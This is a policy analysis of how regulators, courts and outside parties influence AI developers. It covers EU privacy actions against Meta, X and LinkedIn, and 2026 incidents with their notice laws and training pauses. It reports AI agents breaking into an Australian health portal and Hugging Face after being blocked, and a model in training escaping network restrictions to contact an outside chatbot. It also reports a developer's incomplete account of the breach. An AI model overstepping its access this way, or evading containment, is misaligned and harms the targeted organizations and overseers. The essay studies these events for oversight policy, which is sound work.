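*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critical account of the case, reports that the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked for urgent action. The DPC asked Meta to wait, and on June 14 Meta agreed, saying it was "disappointed" by the request. According to heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being*, the DPC had at first wanted to approve the plan but reconsidered after protests, so noyb probably helped bring about the pause. Britain's privacy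 regulator, the ICO, had also asked Meta to pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

The DPC (2024) credited the pause to "intensive engagement" with Meta. It had not issued an order, and EU privacy law does not require a permit for training. Meta could have gone ahead and risked a fine or a later ban. That risk was real, because the DPC had already fined Facebook 1.2 billion euros over data transfers to the United States.

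### Legitimate interest and the right to object

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which people must give in advance. Meta relied on another, called "legitimate interest," which lets a company use data without asking people first. The company must have a lawful and specific purpose, need the data for that purpose, and not override people's interests and rights. People can still object to this use of their data.

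The choice of legal basis matters because many people never respond to such notices. Under legitimate interest, Meta can train on their posts unless they object, but if it needed consent, it would have to leave those posts out.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, how the law applied to AI models. The board extended its usual eight-week deadline because the subject was complex, and issued its opinion on December 17. It accepted that legitimate interest could justify training, depending on the circumstances. Meta sent the DPC a revised plan in February 2025 and announced in April that it would start training on May 27. The wait for the board's opinion lasted about three and a half months, nearly a third of the delay.

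### What Meta changed

Meta's original objection form required users to give reasons, according to a notice from Poland's regulator, UODO, titled *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence*. The DPC (2025) listed the improvements Meta made before it resumed.

| | June 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | June 26, 2024 | May 27, 2025 |
| Notice | Notifications in 2024 | A second round, about six weeks ahead |
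| Objection form | Users had to give reasons | Easier to use, and available in the apps and across Europe |
| Technical protection | Earlier safeguards | Updated removal of identifying details, data filters and output filters |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |

Meta said in June 2024 that it would use only public content, but its 2025 plan also covered people's interactions with its AI features.

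The DPC's request delayed Meta's use of one source of data by eleven months and attached conditions to that use. There is no sign that it delayed a model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before it had used the European posts. Without the request, Meta would almost certainly have started using the posts in June 2024, and some might have gone into Llama 4. Waiting did Meta little harm because it had plenty of other data and kept its chips busy training on that.

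LinkedIn made larger changes to the data itself. It told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to start training on European members' data that November. After the regulator raised concerns, LinkedIn agreed to use fewer types of data, from a shorter period. It also added filters for potentially sensitive material, such as trade union content, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The DPC says it has not approved either company's training or found it compliant. It required Meta to report on how well its safeguards work, and first expected that report in October 2025. The DPC's annual report, published in June 2026, says Meta's report is due once the company completes a training run with European data, which suggests that no such run had finished when the DPC was writing. The regulator will therefore get its evidence after a model has learned from the posts.

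### The Cologne ruling

On May 12, 2025, a consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the training. The court refused on May 23, four days before the start date. Because the case was urgent, the judges made only a preliminary assessment.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose, an AI assistant suited to regional customs, and saw no reliable way to achieve it without the posts. It then weighed that purpose against users' interests. The court reasoned that anyone who posted after June 26, 2024 should have expected AI training because Meta had announced it. People could not have expected it for older posts, but they could object or make those posts private. The 2024 pause helped Meta in court because it gave users eleven months of warning.

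The court's reasoning is weaker for people who appear in someone else's posts. A child in a photo on a kindergarten's public page has no account to object from, and Meta gave institutions' accounts no way to object. The court acknowledged this but considered the remaining harm fairly small, partly because the posts were already public and Meta would remove some identifying details.

The GDPR also generally forbids using sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, without a special exception. The court agreed that Meta's training data would contain some, but held that for sensitive details about third parties, the ban would apply only after the person concerned asked Meta to remove them. It gave some weight to the EU AI Act's aim of making Europe a leader in AI. It also said that a full trial might have to refer the question to the European Court of Justice, which could quite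 possibly reach a different outcome.

Pesch argues that the judges gave too much weight to a short statement that the DPC published the night before the hearing. The statement listed Meta's improvements but cited no GDPR provisions. Two people who attended the hearing, one from the plaintiff's side, told Pesch that the judges had expressed the opposite view in the courtroom.

The regulator in Hamburg, where Meta has an office, had planned to bar the company from training on German users' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). It dropped the plan after the ruling, saying it wanted a consistent European position. The court had relied partly on the fact that the DPC had not prohibited the training and wanted to monitor it first. Hamburg then relied on the court, and Meta started training before any of the three had conducted a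 full review.

An injunction might not have changed much, because the case concerned consumers in Germany and Meta could probably have left out their posts and trained on those from the rest of Europe. A Dutch foundation sought an injunction in another German court a month after training began, but the judges dismissed its request in August 2025 because they did not consider the matter urgent.

### X and the data already used for Grok

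X started processing European users' public posts for Grok on May 7, 2024. Users could keep their posts out by making their accounts private or contacting the company, but X did not add a dedicated opt-out until mid-July, and a technical mistake made it unavailable to some users at first. The DPC said that X refused to stop the processing or postpone the next version of Grok, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*.

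In August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to suspend the processing. The DPC (2024) said no lead regulator in the EU had taken such action before. X called the proposed orders "draconian" but gave the court a binding promise to stop using posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1. *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that X made the promise permanent on September 4 and that its lawyer said the company had already deleted the data.

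As The Irish Times describes it, the undertaking covered the posts and did not require X to delete or retrain a model. But the judge had said in August that X's letter indicated the data was "now being used to train" Grok, according to the DPC's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X’s AI tool* (2024). Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan* reports Noyb's complaint that nobody had explained what happened to the data X's systems had already taken in.

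X told the court that it had used less than 0.001 percent of European users' public posts. If that is right, the posts probably had little effect on Grok, and an order to retrain the whole model would have been hard to justify.

In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European posts to train Grok (*Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company*). The DPC concluded four large inquiries that year, but it did not conclude this one.

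The DPC had more influence over Meta than over X, largely because Meta told it about the plan three months before the intended start. X says it also corresponded with the DPC at length before the case, but the DPC's lawyer told the court that the matter had become urgent once X confirmed when it had begun processing the data.

### Why a model cannot give data back

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. One post can affect a huge number of weights, and later text changes the same weights again. Deleting the post from the company's files does not change the weights.

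The model may still be able to repeat some of what it learned. Pesch cites studies in which researchers extracted training text from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude. A filter can block such output, but the information stays in the weights.

The Cologne court recognized that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta promised to leave such data out of future training runs so that the information would gradually fade, but this does not change the current model. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's regulator, the IDPC, told users to object before the end of May 2025 if they wanted to keep their past posts out of training.

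Before training, a developer can filter a set of posts out of its data. Afterwards, the surest way to remove their influence is to train again without them, which could take months for a large model. If the developer saved a copy of the model from before it used the posts, it can restart from there. A regulator that expects a legal dispute could therefore ask the developer to add the disputed data last, so that removing it would mean repeating only the end of the run.

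### Retraining, deletion and limits on use

The DPC had also asked the board what should happen after a developer trains a model unlawfully (EDPB, 2024). Regulators can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing, and order a company to erase data or retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The lawyer Odia Kagan says they may also order the company to delete the model if that is proportionate. Regulators must consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. Deletion is harder to justify if retraining would solve the problem.

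A fine leaves the model unchanged. Erasing the training data keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the current one. A regulator can block access to the model in one country, as Italy's tried to do with the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but the developer can still offer it elsewhere. Only retraining or deleting the model removes what it has already learned, and neither can recall copies of weights that the developer has published.

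Developers also have a possible defense. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, unlawful training should not make a model's later use unlawful if the model is anonymous, so that using it no longer involves personal data. The extraction studies make anonymity difficult to prove for a large language model.

By the end of 2025, the DPC had not made Meta, LinkedIn or X delete or retrain a model. Such an order might come too late to have much effect. Developers often replace their models, and the inquiry into X was still open more than a year after the company first used the posts. A developer that receives a retraining order after two years may already have retired the model, and could comply by leaving the data out of a run it was planning anyway.

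The possibility of deletion can still help a regulator negotiate before training. If a developer sees a 5 percent chance of having to delete a model worth $2 billion, its expected loss is $100 million, which is probably far more than the cost of clearer notices, a better objection form and some filtering. But the developer has to believe that the regulator might order deletion, and the settlement with X gave it little reason to believe that.

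## What outside parties are told and when: the Medicare portal breach and notice laws

Meta told Ireland's regulator about its training plans three months before the intended start, which left time to negotiate. Australia's government got no such warning in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that does tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, broke into a government health data portal. OpenAI didn't report the breach until September. Australia had several ways to put pressure on the company in the meantime, but didn't know it had a reason to.

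### What the agent did

The agent's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI gives its models many such questions so that they learn to find and interpret public information, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's statement.

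The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19 in Australia (still June 18 in the United States), it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents the government released to parliament. The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It did so, and also copied internal files and wrote files to the server. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer."

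The portal held no patient histories or bank details, and Albanese later described the direct effects as minor.

The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was still in training and evaluation, so the breach did not involve a customer or internal deployment in the usual sense. A law that takes effect when a company releases a model or starts using it may not cover one that is still in training. But the agent had access to the live internet, so it could harm people who did not know it existed.

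### Ninety-eight days

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 12 | 55 | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 | OpenAI and, from September 11, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 19 to September 24 | 5 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials as well |

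After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs and discovered the Medicare breach, which its security team had documented by August 12. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it. If Hugging Face had also missed the attack on its servers, the Medicare breach might still be unknown.

OpenAI then waited 29 days because it wanted to give Australia a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). But the account it gave was incomplete. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In its later public statement, by IT-Online's summary, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A warning in August would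 have been more useful, even if it was also incomplete.

The government also lost some time. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency took until September 15 to confirm the weakness and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI had a partnership with a very large data center project that needed the government's clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It also wanted an exemption from Australian copyright law for training, which the government had refused. Because Marles did not know about the breach, he could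 not use the clearance or the exemption to get an explanation or a promise of better safeguards.

Quicker detection might have helped more than quicker notice. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and alerted staff. If it had taken those steps in June, the attack on Hugging Face a month later might not have happened. A rule requiring a report within days of discovery would not have helped during the first 55 days, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the breach.

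### Australia's response

OpenAI became much more cooperative after Albanese made the breach public. It apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to testify before a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Kwon said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would give notice of future breaches immediately and review tests going back to November 2025. The company had also paused training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models.

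Australia has not punished OpenAI. In early November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any Australian law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers before writing new ones. But such laws usually require intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend the breach. A government review has therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offense, which would make a company criminally responsible for harm caused by its model if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

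On November 10 the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and introduce a law in 2027. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the planned duties. Frontier developers would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents "rapidly," and keep up with changing standards. The government has not decided which companies the law would cover, how quickly they would have to report or what the penalties would be.

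Australia already requires firms to disclose intrusions into their own systems within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE reports that the new rules may copy that deadline. With a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12, the government would have learned of the breach by August 15, well before Marles met Altman.

A company may hesitate to report quickly if the report can be used to fine it. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's 46 recommendations, one of which would bar regulators from basing penalties on what a company must report. Regulators could still penalize the company for what they found out independently. The government did not mention this protection in its announcement, but it has agreed to explore the idea. The protection seems worthwhile for a breach that nobody else has detected, since without a report there would be no penalty anyway.

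The new law would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. The government has little direct authority over a training run in another country, so its leverage would come from controlling developers' access to Australian customers and sites. It is also encouraging companies to train in Australia, partly because it expects this to give officials more "access and influence."

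### The EU AI Act

The European Union requires developers to report both large models and serious incidents. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and other information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of 50 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 1.5 billion euros.

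The known uses of these powers so far are requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent the first ones on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

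The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The act is even harder to apply to the model that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI never planned to sell it.

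The duty to report incidents is also vague. Developers of systemic-risk models must report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but two cases in 2026 had different results:

- Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard for sharing answers and leaving each other hints. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI filed an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).
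- OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems," a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

Developers have similar discretion when no law applies. OpenAI decided that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its own standard for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access."

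### How much of a run is left after notice

The two-week deadline for large models looks slow, but it leaves most of a long training run ahead. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days.

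| Point in the run | Day | Share of the run still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Total passes 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 2.9 | 98% |
| Latest notice, two weeks after that | 16.9 | 88% |
| Total passes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York | 28.9 | 80% |
| Run ends at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 144.7 | 0% |

Notice should normally come even sooner. A developer that has reserved 100,000 chips for five months knows it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks to give notice may start before training does.

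If a developer waited until it had crossed the threshold, the value of the notice would depend on the length of the run. With a million of the same chips, the run would take 14.5 days, and notice on the last permitted day would leave about four hours of training. This problem is probably uncommon, since developers with bigger clusters tend to train bigger models, and frontier runs still seem to last several months.

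A more basic limitation is that the notice comes before anyone knows what the model can do. On day 17 the Commission would learn that a very large model was in training, but not whether it would be good at breaking into servers. It could use the remaining 128 days to ask about the developer's safeguards, such as whether agents in training can reach the live internet, which would have been a very good question to ask OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

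### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
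|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Notice that a model will pass the threshold | Within two weeks | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
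| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 has the more explicit rules on internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's act adopts much of California's approach. These summaries give a state some view of a stage that Kwon and Casper found outsiders could barely see. But the state sees only what the developer has assessed, up to three months late, and a model still in evaluation may not count as in internal use.

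SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Australian Medicare breach. The law covers "critical safety incidents," such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and the controls it got around weren't OpenAI's. Pho (2026) pointed out the same gap for the Hugging Face attack in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, two weeks before the Medicare breach became public. The RAISE Act also focuses on catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the breach even if it had been in force.

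If the breach had qualified and the reporting period had started on August 12, New York would have received a report by August 15 and California by August 27. Neither state would have had to tell the Australian government. The three laws require developers to report to the authorities that enforce them, but not to the organizations their models attack. A foreign government would have to rely on an official in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels choosing to inform it.

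OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Medicare breach fits that description almost exactly. The proposal also addresses the longest delay in the case, the 55 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. OpenAI has an interest in the change, since it has already tightened its monitoring and the law would make competitors do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad idea.

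SB 53's fines are a weaker point. The  maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A developer that feared bad publicity more than the fine might choose to stay silent, at least if it expected nobody to find out. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter to any frontier developer.

### Whether any authority can stop a run

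None of the three laws gives an authority an express power to halt a training run. The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply to models on the European market. These powers suit a hosted model, because its developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the Commission can't use them to shut down a cluster in Texas. It could perhaps demand safety measures that affect how a developer trains its next version. In California and New York, officials can seek fines for missing reports and false statements.

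SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. Before starting to train a model, developers would have needed to be able to shut it down completely, including during training. The developer would still have controlled the shutdown.

A court may be able to do more under older laws. If California wins its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the judge's order could cover training. But the state sued about four months after the attack, when a 145-day run that started on the day of the attack would have been nearly over.

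Notice can still be useful when the authority receiving it cannot stop anything, because others may have leverage that it lacks. A government that learns of a breach can delay its decision on a data center, a customer can suspend a contract, and an insurer or lender can ask questions before it signs. Australia had leverage through the data center clearances, but it needed the email a month earlier, sent to someone who would read it the same day.

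### Limits of compute thresholds

Caputo (2025) and Goemans and colleagues (2026) object that thresholds based on training compute miss improvements from post-training, inference (running the finished model) and the software around the model. A developer can often get better answers by letting the model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once. The developer can also connect the model to tools such as a browser, a code editor or a memory of earlier attempts.

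The objection is only partly right about post-training. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its 10^26 FLOP threshold, and the EU also uses a cumulative total. But a model's skills may improve out of proportion to the compute added. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10^24 to train the model to find software flaws, the total of 9.5 × 10^25 is still below California's threshold, even though the model may have become far better at hacking.

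The objection is stronger for inference and surrounding software, since neither adds to the training compute total. The agents on DseWiki, for example, saved results for later agents, and some tested the site for security flaws. The FLOP used to train one agent would be a poor guide to what 3,103 of them could do with a shared noticeboard.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute is one of the few things a developer knows before training starts. Capability tests measure danger better, but developers can't run them until they have a model, and by then they have spent most of the money. A threshold is also easy to check, and it spares small companies and universities much paperwork. It only has to identify the models that officials should look at, and they can use other evidence to decide which ones are dangerous.

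Lawmakers also left room to correct the thresholds and definitions. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it, and can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

These replies seem sufficient for a notice law, where including a harmless model only means that its developer files one more form. They would be less convincing if crossing the threshold triggered a ban. Thresholds also had little to do with the failure in Australia. OpenAI trains some of the largest models in the world, so any plausible threshold would have covered it. The problems were that OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach, no law clearly required a report, and the model was at a stage that most rules don't cover.

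Australia has not yet decided whether to use a test based on compute, capability, revenue or something else. One option is to apply the incident rules to everything a frontier developer builds, regardless of model size, because a government whose server has been hacked by a model is unlikely to care how much compute was used to train it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can also learn about a model by sending people into the company. The Australian committee's final report recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. For companies that train abroad, it suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. There is some precedent for outsiders examining a developer from within, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic in 2026.

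An embedded evaluator can see things a developer would not think to report, or would prefer not to. The evaluator can ask why agents in training have internet access, read the security team's findings and notice when staff stop following a rule. An incident report, by contrast, describes something that has already gone wrong, and the developer chooses the wording.

The Medicare case gives a rough idea of how much such access would have helped. OpenAI's own employees missed the breach for 55 days, and finding it took a search through billions of runs, so a handful of visitors would probably have missed it too. But they could have learned of it in mid-August, once the security team had written it up. If they had been free to tell the Australian government, the 29-day delay might have shrunk to a few days.

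That freedom is hard to secure because an evaluator who comes at the company's invitation usually has to accept its confidentiality terms, and may not be invited back after embarrassing it. An evaluator with a legal right of entry and a duty to report serious incidents would be in a much stronger position, but companies would have more reason to keep sensitive discussions from the evaluator. Australia's planned law would require developers to allow independent evaluation, but the government has not yet settled how much access evaluators would get. The level of access will largely determine whether they learn of the next breach before the victim does.

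## Delaying a training run: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

No authority had clear power to halt a frontier training run in 2026, but OpenAI paused its own runs twice and Anthropic delayed its own once. Hugging Face contributed substantially to both of OpenAI's pauses by noticing that it was under attack. Outsiders seem to have had less influence on Anthropic's delay.

| | OpenAI, announced August 18 | OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Anthropic, November to January |
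|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | The start of pretraining for the next model |
| What continued | Smaller runs | Work on less capable models | Smaller-scale research |
| Stated reason | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking | A model in training reached the internet | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

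### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI explained the August slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model often acts through tools, so another escape was more likely there than in pretraining. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, which suggests the public learned of it only after it ended. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run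 was still on hold.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced it on July 21, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training that involved tools. Without Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have carried on until at least August 7, when it determined that Astra might have critical hacking skills. That internal finding might have led to some sort of slowdown anyway.

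A public letter had also called for preparations to slow frontier development, as the blogger thezvi describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The letter probably mattered less than the attack, since OpenAI stopped the particular kind of work that had gone wrong.

### The September pause

On September 20, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions during a search test that it was supposed to do offline. It reached an outside chatbot, tried a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff had 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were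 expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI then extended the stop to its other most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. Its safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run) had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That count seems to begin with the incident, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter. OpenAI's statement could mean that it stopped only work involving tools, so some pretraining may have continued.

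OpenAI didn't need anyone outside to tell it about this incident, but it had expanded its monitoring because of the Hugging Face attack. Before that expansion, it had overlooked the Medicare breach for 55 days. Hugging Face therefore deserves some credit for the September pause too. Australia may have influenced when OpenAI went public, since the prime minister revealed the Medicare breach on September 24 and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) appeared three days later.

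### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced a six-week delay for a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and had limited its staff's use of one model during further testing. Neither step had a six-week limit. Some reports confused these measures, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), which reported that Anthropic was holding back the release of its latest model for six weeks.

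Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and security. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of both than it had at the time, and that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

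The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had made its decision by October 26, when it disclosed in its prospectus a delay of "more than a month". The November 3 elections and the Center for AI Safety's statement of November 18 came later, so neither can have caused the decision. Anthropic may still have expected Congress to take more interest in AI. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. If Anthropic expected a law, it had good reason to try out the rules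 it would like the law to contain.

The Hugging Face attack had some influence here too. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the growing use of AI to build AI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Still, the decision seems to have been mostly Anthropic's own.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay. An embedded evaluator could check Anthropic's original schedule.

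Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make little difference to overall progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

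The estimate is this low mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Suppose a 20-week run is delayed by six weeks, and research in that time lets the company reach the same result with 10 percent less compute. The run then takes 18 weeks and finishes only four weeks late. Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time.

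### What a stop involves

Stopping a training run and resuming it later is technically easy. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume, such as its place in the data. After a stop, the developer loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then. Developers need checkpoints anyway, because chips and network equipment often fail in a large cluster. If 100,000 chips cost $2.50 an hour each and the software saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most $250,000 of computing.

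A model that is attacking someone's server has to be stopped much faster. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, IT之家 reports. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own working shutdown. In September, staff took more than 250 times as long to stop the model after the alert. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order, so someone still has to notice the problem and decide to act. The system matters less for pretraining, where a model takes no actions.

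Idle chips cost far more than lost work. For six weeks, or 42 days, the bill would be

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 × 42 = $252 million.

At the same rate, a two-week delay would cost $84 million and an 11-day delay $66 million. The cost is lower if the chips do other work in the meantime. If that work is worth 80 percent as much as the training, a six-week delay costs about $50 million. Even the full $252 million is less than a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Losing ground to competitors may cost a developer much more, but nobody outside the company can estimate that reliably.

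OpenAI's new safeguards may eventually cost more than its pauses did. The company estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If 100,000 chips ran only monitored inference for a year, the extra cost would be about $438 million.

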